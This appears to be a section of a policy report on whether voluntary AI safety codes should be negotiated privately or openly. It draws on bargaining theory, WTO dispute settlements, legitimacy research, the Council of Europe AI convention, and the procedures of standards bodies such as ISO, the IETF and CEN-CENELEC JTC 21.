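Voters may also choose leaders based on how they expect them to handle future disputes. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models this choice and shows how a reputation for toughness can leave a leader's own side worse off. In the model, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries in the short term and, in extreme cases, agree to worse deals than dovish leaders would.

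### When an audience is useful to a negotiator

An audience can also strengthen a negotiator's position. Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who is constrained at home can get better terms abroad, because the other side knows she cannot accept less. Later writers call this the Schelling conjecture.

Perry and Samuelson reach a related result in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (1994). In their model, only one of the two negotiators represents a constituency. With closed doors, the constituents vote on the final agreement. With open doors, they can also end the talks after the other side rejects an offer. The constituents may learn something from a rejection, which makes rejecting an offer more rewarding for the other side, presumably because the constituents come to expect less. But they may also end the talks, which makes rejection riskier. In the model the second effect is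 stronger, so the other side rejects fewer offers and the constituents' negotiator can ask for more.

For AI codes, this result depends on who can end the talks. A company's board can order its negotiator to leave, and officials who want a signing ceremony have reason to fear that it will. The public can complain about the talks but can end them only by pressuring its government. Letting everyone watch could therefore strengthen the companies more than the public.

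Leventoğlu and Tarar's *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* models two countries whose leaders can make public commitments that would be damaging to break. Each side already knows what the other wants, and leaders use commitments only as leverage, whereas other work treats them as signals of a leader's determination. If both leaders make such commitments, war becomes possible. Kucik and Pelc cite an earlier article by Leventoğlu and Tarar for the point that a promise of privacy prevents an escalation of public demands that nobody can satisfy.

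In an invented example of this trap, two sides are dividing 10 points and would split them equally if neither made a commitment. One side publicly vows to take no less than 7, and would lose 8 points by breaking the vow. The other does better to accept 3 than to get nothing, so the vow gains the first side 2 points. But if both sides make the same vow at the same time, they demand 14 points in total. Whoever backs down gets 3 points and loses 8, so both prefer no deal. This happens even though neither side misjudged the other's preferences and each had a sensible reason for making the vow.

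Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also assumes that bargainers lose something by conceding, and that the loss depends on what they demanded. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other still agree immediately. Dutta represents familiarity by assuming that they will not stick to a course of action if another would suit both better. The executives and officials who negotiate AI commitments are few and meet often, so they might avoid the trap even in public. But the model also has outcomes with delay, and a newcomer to the talks might not share the others' understanding.

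These models differ on who gains from openness. In Perry and Samuelson's, it strengthens the side with constituents. In Fingleton and Raith's, unskilled agents bargain aggressively for the sake of their reputations, which makes bargaining less efficient overall. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's, leaders make public commitments to gain an advantage, but risk war when both sides do so. Much of the difference comes from how many sides have an audience. Perry and Samuelson gave only one side constituents, so the other was free to give way. The other two models put pressure on both sides. AI companies have boards and investors, and governments have voters and legislatures, so talks on a code look more like the two-sided case, in which openness is more likely to cause deadlock.

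### What private trade settlements did to other countries

The best measurement of harm to absent parties comes from disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that thinks another's trade barrier breaks the rules can bring a complaint. The two must first consult in private, and if they do not settle, a panel can issue a public ruling. Kucik and Pelc report that 63% of disputes never reach a ruling. About half of those end in an agreed settlement, and in the rest the complainant drops the case.

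WTO rules require a country that lowers a barrier for one member to lower it for all. Both parties to a dispute may prefer to avoid this, because the complainant wants the market to itself and the defendant wants to admit as few foreign competitors as possible. In an earlier case, Japan responded to American pressure over beef by creating a category for a kind of beef that only the United States exported, then opening its market to that category alone.

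Outsiders find such deals hard to detect. Countries that settled before a ruling notified the WTO of the terms in nine pages on average, while those that settled after a ruling used 28. Hungary and Croatia sent a single sentence saying they had found a satisfactory solution.

Kucik and Pelc therefore collected 242 disputes about goods, using data from 1995 to 2011, and recorded how much of the disputed products each defendant imported from each trading partner over the following five years. They compared imports from the complainant with imports from other members in the same dispute, adjusting for the size of the economies, whether both countries were democracies, earlier trade in those products and total trade.

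They estimate that after an early settlement, a defendant imported about $750,000 a year from the complainant and $484,000 from another member. By those figures, imports from the complainant were 55% higher, although the article's text gives 68%. After a public ruling, the difference was $75,000, or 4%, and was not statistically significant.

This pattern fits the claim that private deals favour the parties who negotiate them, but the contrast between the two kinds of dispute is less certain than it looks. Kucik and Pelc tested whether each advantage differed from zero, but not whether one was larger than the other. A rough calculation from their published estimates suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. When Parsons and colleagues re-ran Kucik and Pelc's data and code in 2022, most of the seven claims they checked reproduced and the rest missed narrowly,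 so a calculation error is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

Some barriers affect the complainant more than anyone else, so it would naturally gain the most from their removal. If disputes over such barriers settled early more often, they could produce the same pattern without any collusion. Kucik and Pelc considered anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices) the most likely example, but 24 of the anti-dumping cases went to a ruling and only six settled early. They also found that power made little difference, since complainants kept their advantage when the study left out cases brought by the United States and the EU.

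Kucik and Pelc also argue that outsiders would be better off if more disputes reached a ruling. Members that took no part in a dispute exported an average of $1.67 million a year to the defendant after early settlements and $2.95 million after rulings. This is weaker evidence, because disputes that reach a ruling may already involve larger markets.

The WTO also allows other members to join the consultations as third parties. Kucik and Pelc confirm earlier findings that this makes settlement less likely. One of those studies found that the odds fell by more than half on average, and that five third parties made agreement almost impossible. But when the parties did settle with others present, the benefits seem to have spread more widely. Kucik and Pelc estimate that one third party raised annual imports from each non-participating member from $1.9 million to more than $3.5 million, regardless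 of how much the third party had at stake. Third parties join to protect their own interests, but their presence makes it harder to tailor a deal to the complainant.

Kucik and Pelc also tested more directly whether third parties prevent favouritism. If so, the complainant's lead over non-participants should shrink as more third parties join, but their statistical test detected no such change. Third parties may also be drawn to disputes with larger markets at stake. Kucik and Pelc adjusted for existing trade but did not test this possibility separately.

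They see the secrecy of the terms as the main problem and would leave the talks private. They point to US competition law, which requires a judge to confirm that a settlement between the Justice Department and a company is in the public interest, and suggest that the WTO's director-general could approve early settlements in a similar way. The reviewer would need enough information about the terms to judge them. They also describe an older practice in which a small group of countries negotiated package deals in private and then presented them to the wider membership for approval. This "club model" drew heavy criticism and has largely disappeared.

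Outsiders can usually read an AI code, unlike a trade settlement. Successive public drafts, as in the EU process, may show which terms changed together. But readers cannot tell from a published confidentiality clause which results it will hide, and negotiators can leave side promises out of the text. Trading partners left out of a WTO settlement also had a legal right to equal treatment and a place to complain. People affected by an AI code may have neither, so they could fare worse in a private deal than those trading partners did.

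### Assumptions that AI codes may not meet

In a bargaining model, the buyer and seller stay the same throughout, but AI companies can refuse to join a voluntary code or leave it later. Meta refused to sign the EU text, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord. With two developers, the package in the example can fail. If one offers its models for free download, anyone can test them, and confidentiality is worth only 2 to it. The package leaves this company at −1, so it refuses to sign. If customers then move to it because it releases models without waiting for tests, and the other developer loses 3 as a result, that developer also ends at −1 and withdraws. Negotiating in private would not save this deal. The negotiators would have to find terms that suit both companies, or make the code work with only one of them.

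The models also tend to end when the parties agree, but signatories of a voluntary code still have to decide whether to keep their promises. A developer that received confidentiality but neglected testing would get +5 instead of +2, while the government would get −2. Officials who expect this may refuse the trade even if the talks are private. They could make confidentiality conditional on completed tests, so that each side can withhold its half of the trade.

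If talks fail, a WTO complainant can ask for a ruling. A government may have no such fallback when a company rejects a code that no law supports, which would give the company an advantage in negotiations. Private talks can make it harder for outsiders to see which concessions resulted from that advantage, though they do not change the advantage itself.

The argument for closed drafting depends most on the assumption that audiences punish concessions. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the idea that leaders who compromise lose their constituents' respect, and tests how they can avoid this. AI developers that agree to outside testing may even win praise from customers, employees and the press. If that praise were worth 4 to them, testing alone would give them +1 and the government +5. They would accept testing in public without the confidentiality clause, and the absent group would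 lose nothing.

Investors watching the same talks might be less pleased, so the effect of openness depends on whose opinion the company cares about most. Companies also receive public praise when they make a promise, possibly long before anyone can check whether they did the testing. Open drafting could therefore encourage companies to make promises they are slow to carry out. Closing the formal meetings to avoid this would help little if the signing remained public, and opening them might only move the hard bargaining into private calls.

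## Legitimacy

Outsiders can have good reason to reject a code that suits everyone who negotiated it. Having reason to accept a code is also different from actually accepting it. People may distrust a sound code because newspapers misreport it, or fail to challenge a poor one because few of them have read it. Political philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" for the acceptance a rule deserves, while social scientists often use it for the acceptance a rule gets. Surveys and experiments measure only the latter, so evidence that openness makes people more content does not show that they ought to be.

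### Input, throughput and output

Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in a decision, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy depends on how well the decision works for the people it affects. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how fairly and competently the decision-making process was run.

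A code might require developers to have outside experts test each model before release. This clause has more input legitimacy if independent testers, smaller developers and people whom an unsafe model might harm had a say in who counts as an outside expert. It has more throughput legitimacy if the drafters gave everyone the same notice, answered objections and disclosed their ties to the companies. Its output legitimacy depends on whether the tests find dangerous models in time and whether the benefits justify the burden.

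Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for narrow participation, and broad participation for poor results. A fair procedure cannot make up for either problem, but a corrupt or biased one discredits both the participation and the results. Closed drafting gives outsiders little input and no way to check the procedure, so acceptance of the code has to depend on its results, which may take years to appear. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver sees a similar imbalance across AI governance, which often favours output legitimacy, such as efficiency and accuracy, while limited transparency and participation weaken its input legitimacy.

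Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore asked in *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007) how private standards gain authority without state backing. One such scheme is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives its economic, social and environmental members equal voting power. A few firms join at first for commercial reasons, such as keeping customers or ending a boycott. The scheme then has to attract more firms, which tend to want easier standards, without losing the campaigners who want stricter ones. It gains political authority if both groups come to see it as the right place to settle their disputes and stay even when a decision goes against them. AI codes are still at the stage of attracting firms. Meta stayed out of the EU code, and a company that signs only when the terms suit it has not yet accepted the code's authority in this sense.

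### Consent and the people who did not sign

The best argument for excluding outsiders from drafting is that a voluntary code binds only those who sign it. Two firms that draw up a contract do not owe their neighbours a part in the negotiations. If a developer promises to test its models more thoroughly than the law requires, outsiders lose nothing they were entitled to. Including them in the drafting would let them delay someone else's promise, and the developer might respond by promising less.

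This argument compares the code with having no code. Even by that comparison, a code can harm people who never agreed to it, as the confidentiality clause did in the earlier bargaining example. Competition law forbids price-fixing for the same reason, although every firm in a cartel has consented to it. Codes also affect outsiders through the law, in three ways.

A company can use the EU code as proof that it complies with the AI Act, so the code's drafters influence how far the Act protects, in practice, people who have no part in the code. Unver makes a similar point about the Act's technical standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, so the standards have nearly the force of regulation even though they are formally voluntary.

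Legislators can also use a code as a model for legislation. A letter published by the Office of Sara Jacobs, a member of the US Congress, quotes the Biden administration calling companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". If legislators write those obligations, they may start from definitions and categories that the companies helped to choose.

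Finally, a code can give legislators a reason not to pass a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and has a 40% chance of passing if there is no code. The expected value to the public is then 4. Suppose also that a voluntary code is worth 3, and that the law would replace it if passed. If the code cuts the law's chances to 10%, the expected value falls to 3.7, but if it cuts them only to 20%, the expected value rises to 4.4. A code that improves on the present situation may therefore leave the public worse off if it reduces the pressure for a law too much.

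Defenders of closed drafting can reply that later lawmaking supplies the missing consent. Elected legislators can examine, amend or reject a text before it binds anyone, and many good laws began as private drafts. The reply is strong when a parliament debates a code's contents as a bill. It is weaker for the EU code, because legislators approved the code's role before anyone had written it. It fails when a code prevents legislation, because legislators then have no bill to examine.

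### Whether openness raises acceptance

Some of the best evidence on how observers react to open and closed processes comes from *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by Jenny de Fine Licht, Naurin and two other colleagues. In its experiments, people read scenarios about representatives making decisions in a school. The scenarios varied in how open the process was and whether the decision-makers explained themselves afterwards. Transparency could increase acceptance of the procedure, but decision-makers who met in private also gained acceptance if they justified the outcome carefully. An open process gained more acceptance than this only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation.

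Explaining the reasons for decisions may therefore achieve much of what people hope to gain from opening the process. Open sessions also risk exposing haggling and confusion to an audience. De Fine Licht's *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011) found that transparency could reduce the perceived legitimacy of decisions about health-care priorities. Her *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) found less favourable effects where decisions set human life or well-being against money than in areas such as culture and leisure. Drafters of an AI safety code often face that kind of choice, for example when deciding how much testing is worth its cost.

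These experiments used short written accounts, and the readers had little at stake. A campaigner who has followed a code for a year may be harder to satisfy with a well-written explanation.

Negotiated rulemaking in the United States is a stronger form of openness, in which affected groups help write the text. Normally a US agency drafts a regulation, publishes it for comment, then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first convenes a committee of companies, campaigners and other affected parties to seek consensus on a draft. Public comment still follows. Supporters, including Philip Harter, a lawyer who did much to develop the idea, expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits.

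Cary Coglianese compared negotiated rules with conventional ones, mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency, in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He found that negotiation saved little or no time and that people challenged the negotiated rules in court at least as often. Negotiation also created new disputes, such as over who got a seat and whether the final rule matched the agreement. Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations, included rules that did not come from a completed negotiation, and treated minor lawsuits like serious ones.

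Whether negotiating rules appears to save time depends on which rules are counted. Suppose conventional rules take 30 months. Of ten negotiated rules, seven reach agreement and take 24 months each, while three break down and take 48 months each. The seven successful negotiations each save six months, but the average for all ten is 31.2 months, slightly longer than for conventional rules. An agency deciding whether to convene a committee should use the average for all ten, since it cannot know in advance which talks will fail. The average for the seven is a better estimate of how long rules take when negotiators agree, although those rules may have concerned easier subjects.

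*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, 2000) examined satisfaction rather than speed, using interviews with people who had taken part in negotiated and conventional rulemakings at the same agency. Participants in negotiated rulemaking were more satisfied with the process and the resulting rule, and reported learning more. Coglianese could still be right about lawsuits, because one dissatisfied party can bring a case. But the interviews covered only participants, and people outside the committee may feel differently about a rule it settled before they could comment. A US agency can also impose a rule if the talks fail, which the sponsor of a voluntary code usually cannot do.

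### Unequal use of an open process

Procedural rules such as the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards provide for openness, but a right to take part does little for people who lack the resources to use it. If drafters allow ten working days for comments on a long draft, a large company that assigns five people full time can spend 50 working days on it, while a small charity with one person available for two days can spend only two. Over three such rounds, the company would spend 150 days on the code and the charity six, although both had the same deadline and the same form.

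*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes participation in technology governance as costly and time-consuming, and lack of technical expertise as a common barrier for civil society. Expertise matters most when a company objects that a clause is unworkable. A campaigner who has never run a test the clause requires can't easily tell whether the objection is true, and may have no independent source to ask.

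A consultation's agenda can also exclude people. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, after they have already defined the problem. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States, a large number for such an exercise, to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. But a company that organises a consultation also decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, so it can claim to have considered all sides without giving up any control.

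Participants who meet the drafters separately have a further advantage because they learn which options are still open and can answer an objection before its author knows anyone has replied. Civil society groups complained about model providers' access to the drafters of the EU code. Drafters could publish a record of such meetings and offer others the same time. A sponsor could pay the costs of groups with little money, as Cohen and Suzor suggest companies do.

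Cohen and Suzor doubt that better consultation is enough. They also want outsiders to be able to contest decisions, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers within AI governance, and independent information. Nobody can identify in advance everyone a general-purpose model will affect, so this would help people the drafters overlooked. But it would also reopen compromises that the negotiators had thought final, and some negotiators might offer less as a result.

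### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, rather than a voluntary code. But its drafters also had to decide whether to let outsiders take part, and they left an unusually full record of the dispute.

Civil society groups, academics and companies contributed extensively to the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, then took over. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the committee's September 2022 session, the committee set up a Drafting Group limited to potential parties to the treaty. Outside organisations, both companies and campaigners, remained observers in the plenary but could not join the Drafting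 Group.

Accounts of that decision conflict. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group that attended the committee's next session, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States had proposed the restriction with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. It said the committee had never formally approved the restriction, though the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv, in which anonymous sources said the United States had put pressure on the secretariat. The Council of Europe's list of decisions (2022) records the Drafting Group without any sign of disagreement.

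In January 2023, six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee to reconsider and let them join the Drafting Group or at least observe it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session notes that four member states supported closer observation. According to ICC, the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the restriction, and the other countries agreed. Three critics from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group with observer status, blamed "the urging of non-Member States" in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). That explains only part of what happened, because the United Kingdom is a member, the United States and Canada had no vote, and the member states could have opened the group.

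Schneider told the committee that including outsiders in a negotiation had never meant opening every step to them. He later defended the closed meetings in Swissinfo's *AI regulation*: "The delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in." He said delegates could find a compromise, and convince their governments that they had given everything in the talks, only under those conditions. This is an argument about audience costs in which the audience is the delegates' governments. Euractiv reported that the American request had a different motive, to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Such secrecy also shields a government from its own voters.

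The chair offered observers a substitute. The plenary would meet before and after each Drafting Group session, and any plenary participant could propose wording. Within a few days of each session, all participants would receive the new draft and a rationale for the changes. As planned, this resembles the combination of private discussion and careful justification that did well in de Fine Licht's school experiments, but only people the committee had admitted would receive the rationale.

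CAIDP objected that the committee's decision conflicted with its terms of reference, and that civil society had been welcome to take part when the Council of Europe updated its privacy convention. Observers did comment on every substantive chapter at the first reading in mid-2023, according to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). But some critics told Swissinfo that NGOs could not correct compromises once governments had made them. Before the last session in March 2024, De Capitani predicted in *The CoE Convention on AI* that civil society groups would have less than 24 hours to read the revised text and make their final comments.

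Outsiders saw more of the drafts than of the negotiations. The committee published agendas, lists of participants and lists of decisions. In January 2023, Statewatch published the first full draft, known as the "zero draft", with comments from governments, companies and civil society. Later drafts also became public, and De Capitani, a trustee of CAIDP's European branch, used them to show what had disappeared, such as the zero draft's article on prohibited AI practices, which was missing from the December 2023 version. Readers cannot tell from comparing drafts who asked for a deletion or what they gave in return.

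It also does not show that closed meetings weakened the text. In September 2022, with observers present, some delegations had already warned against burdening innovation and suggested concentrating on the public sector. Industry groups publicly argued for the same limit. In a letter to the US Secretary of State, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and its co-signatories recommended against any binding standards for private industry. More than 90 NGOs and academics signed an open letter asking for the opposite. The Drafting Group excluded both sides, but a government in the group supported the companies' view.

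The main dispute became public despite the confidentiality. Global Partners Digital (2024), another observer, reported that leaks and press commentary had revealed American opposition to covering private companies directly. The final treaty covers them, but each state can choose to apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take other measures.

Several critics accepted the treaty but still objected to how it was drafted. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Adopts First International Treaty on AI Governance* quotes the group's president, Merve Hickok, who repeated its objections to the secrecy but called the treaty a historic moment. The Council of Europe's Secretary General, in a statement carried by Irish Tech News, credited the text to an "open and inclusive approach". The United States was among the first to sign, in September 2024, which supports Schneider's view that more states would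 join if the drafters accommodated them. However, Swissinfo had judged American ratification very unlikely because it needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty is also a test of the claim that elected representatives can supply consent later. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved the draft in April 2024 but regretted its unequal treatment of the public and private sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The text that governments adopted a month later kept that unequal treatment. In 2026 the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Its members could accept or reject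 the treaty but could not amend it. The two votes gave the treaty a form of democratic approval that a voluntary code does not require, but they came too late to change its terms.

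## Open consensus in formal standards bodies

Formal standards bodies ask for objections while the text can still change, and they require drafters to respond. Most let a wide range of people take part, but many keep their meetings and working papers private.

### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. Many other bodies use a similar procedure:

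1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes a standard and explains the need for it. The countries on the relevant committee vote, and several of them must commit experts to the work.
2. **Working group.** Experts from those countries write a working draft. An outside body may supply a starting text, as the US standards institute NIST has begun to do for AI.
3. **Committee draft.** The countries on the committee comment on the draft, sometimes over several rounds.
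4. **Public enquiry.** Each national body consults at home and then votes. Members of the public send comments through their national body.
5. **Handling of objections.** The committee records what it did with each comment and why.
6. **Final vote.** At least two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

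ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, so a single objector can be overruled, but is still entitled to an answer. Under the voting rules, a large enough minority can block a text. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a text that the other 22 support.

### Who may join, watch and read the record

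The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and checks that their procedures are fair, but it doesn't write standards itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical rules that let computers communicate over the internet. It has no formal members, and people take part as individuals.

| | ISO | Developers accredited by ANSI | IETF |
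|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Experts chosen by national bodies, and some partner organisations | Anyone the standard directly and materially affects, sometimes for a fee | Anyone who joins a mailing list |
| Who may watch? | Participants | Practice varies between developers | Anyone |
| What do they archive? | Working papers, for participants; the finished standard is usually for sale | Records that show they followed the procedure; the finished standard is often for sale | Drafts, emails and minutes, all free to the public |

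ANSI also asks for balance. For safety standards, its customary test is that no single interest group, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats on the voting committee. The IETF has no such quota because it does not decide by counting votes. A working group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", which depends on whether the group has properly considered each objection. A company that sends 50 employees to repeat one argument should therefore gain little if the chair applies the rule well.

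The IETF's archive lets anyone see who said what, even decades later. IETF participants still disagree openly, which suggests that attribution does not always silence people. But they mostly argue about the merits of a design, which is easier to do in public than admitting that their employer's product failed a safety test.

In 2000, the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing international standards. WTO rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on such standards where they can, so members wanted to agree on how standards bodies should work. The principles are:

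- **Transparency:** the body publishes information about its work and allows time for written comments.
- **Openness:** relevant bodies from all WTO members can take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the procedure doesn't favour any supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific and technical developments.
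- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- **Development dimension:** the body looks for ways to help developing countries take part in practice.

None of these principles requires public meetings or a public record of who proposed what. A body that publishes its plans and drafts can satisfy the transparency principle even if it deliberates in private. The principles can also conflict, since a committee that takes years to reconcile everyone's views may produce a standard that is no longer relevant.

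### The waiting game

Companies can also reach a common standard without a committee, when one launches a product and the others copy its design. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared the two routes. In their model, a committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

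In a hypothetical example, two firms each want their own method to become the standard. A common standard is worth 10 to the firm whose method is chosen and 6 to the other. If they adopt different methods, neither gains anything. Each firm loses 1 for every month of delay.

In a committee, both firms would rather accept the other's method than never agree, but each hopes the other will give in first. If a firm were known to give in after three months, its rival would wait. So in the balanced solution of this game, each firm gives in at random, with about a 22% chance at each monthly meeting. If both give in at once, they toss a coin. They always agree eventually, after an average delay of about a month and a half, and each firm's expected gain is 6.4.

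Without a committee, each firm must decide every month whether to launch its own method or wait. In equilibrium, each launches with a probability of one half. The average delay is only about ten days, but a third of the time both firms launch in the same month and their products are incompatible. Each firm expects to gain 5, less than it would with a committee.

The committee takes longer to agree as the firms' interests diverge. If winning is worth 12 and losing 4, the average delay rises to three and a half months, although the total value of agreement is still 16. Halving the monthly cost of delay in the original example has the same effect. A committee therefore tends to be slow when a lot depends on whose proposal wins, or when its members can comfortably wait.

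Timothy Simcoe tested the first of these predictions in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using IETF drafts from 1993 to 2003. Over this period, the internet became a large commercial market and the IETF took longer to produce standards. Simcoe measured commercial involvement by comparing how many people discussing a draft used company email addresses with how many used university or similar addresses.

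Drafts with more commercial involvement may also have dealt with harder technology, which would slow the work without any conflict. Simcoe compared drafts meant to become standards with drafts that the IETF publishes only for information. Both go through similar working groups, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays for the standards but not for the informational documents. He concluded that conflict over who would gain from a standard helped explain the slowdown. This was not a randomised experiment, and a standard may need more careful checking than an informational document when companies are about to build on it. But the comparison makes it harder to attribute the delay solely to busier committees or more complicated technology.

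Farrell and Saloner also modelled a mixture of the two routes, in which firms negotiate in a committee but can leave and launch their own product. The mixture did better than the committee alone because the threat of a launch shortens the negotiation.

### Choosing a friendly forum

A sponsor can also avoid a slow or demanding committee by going to another one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled a technology owner choosing which body to ask for an endorsement. A body that favours sponsors is more likely to endorse the technology, but users learn less from its approval. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users.

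Suppose customers will buy a product only if they think there is at least a 70% chance that it is safe. A strict body approves every safe product and one in five unsafe ones. A friendly body approves every safe product and half of the unsafe ones. If customers start out thinking there is a 60% chance that a company's product is safe, the friendly body's approval raises this to 75%, so the company does not need the strict one. If they start at 50%, the friendly body's approval raises this only to 67%, so the company needs the strict body's approval, which raises it to 83%.

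In this model, the companies that users trust most choose the most lenient reviewers. This does little harm when the trust is deserved. But the public may trust a well-known AI developer because its products are popular, even though popularity is weak evidence of good safeguards. That developer could then promote a weak code through a sympathetic sponsor, while a less familiar company with better safeguards has to go through a slower procedure.

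### Competitors in a closed room

A standards committee brings rivals together to agree on what they will sell, so it can break competition law if they use it to exclude another company. Two US Supreme Court cases show how both closed and open procedures can go wrong.

The first is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water was too low, and it had won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and prepared a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, would comply. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted an answer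 suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the answer against Hydrolevel.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable because the people involved had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or profited from it. Hydrolevel had no chance to respond before the letter went out. The scheme would have been much harder to carry out if ASME had notified the affected companies or barred people with a stake in the answer from preparing it.

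*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wires, which would compete with steel. An expert panel had approved the change, but members at the annual meeting made the final decision, and anyone could become a member. Steel producers recruited 230 people, paid for them to join and attend, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The steel producers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying. It noted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they are based on expert judgement and the procedure prevents economic interests from biasing the result.

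Openness therefore reduces legal risk mainly by giving the company that stands to lose a chance to object and appeal, and by leaving a record that a court can check. A 2004 US statute also lets standards developers limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages if their procedures provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, and if they notify the authorities. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. In the EU, under the Commission's competition guidelines, standard-setting is normally unproblematic if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, companies need not comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

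Developers of frontier AI face the same risk if they write a code privately, and an official's presence does not remove it. For example, five of them might agree to release models only after a test that costs more than a small competitor can afford. The test may be necessary, but if the competitor never had a chance to propose a cheaper one, it can argue more convincingly that the test was meant to exclude it.

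### The European committee on AI

CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards, including some to support the EU's AI Act. The standards supporting the Act mainly cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these "harmonised" standards, companies that follow it gain the presumption of compliance that Unver described. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes some of the mistrust of such standards to private bodies making rules that have law-like effect without democratic debate.

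JTC 21's meeting in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries, alongside over 1,000 specialists from the national committees that shadow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. All four follow JTC 21, although the environmental organisation is less active. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission acknowledged that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back.

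According to the same reply, outsiders can see little of the committee's work. Participants may not pass on working documents. If they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they need consent to reveal who attended or whom those people worked for, a restriction similar to the Chatham House Rule. The committee's online platform lists its experts and the national body that appointed each one, but not their employers. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry.

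Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission answered that it had no official statistics, but cited a 2025 questionnaire organised within JTC 21. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Some experts described as independent may be consultants with corporate clients. Suppose a committee of 100 has 45 company employees, 15 consultants who work for companies but call themselves independent, and 40 others. An observer could truthfully report either that 55% of the experts are not from companies or that 60% have commercial ties. Outsiders cannot check how the questionnaire classified people because its results are on a platform they cannot open. A count of experts also does not show how many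 hours each can spend on the work, which matters because companies and charities have unequal resources.

The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems. These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't justify hiding which companies take part. Publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody and would not reveal who said what.

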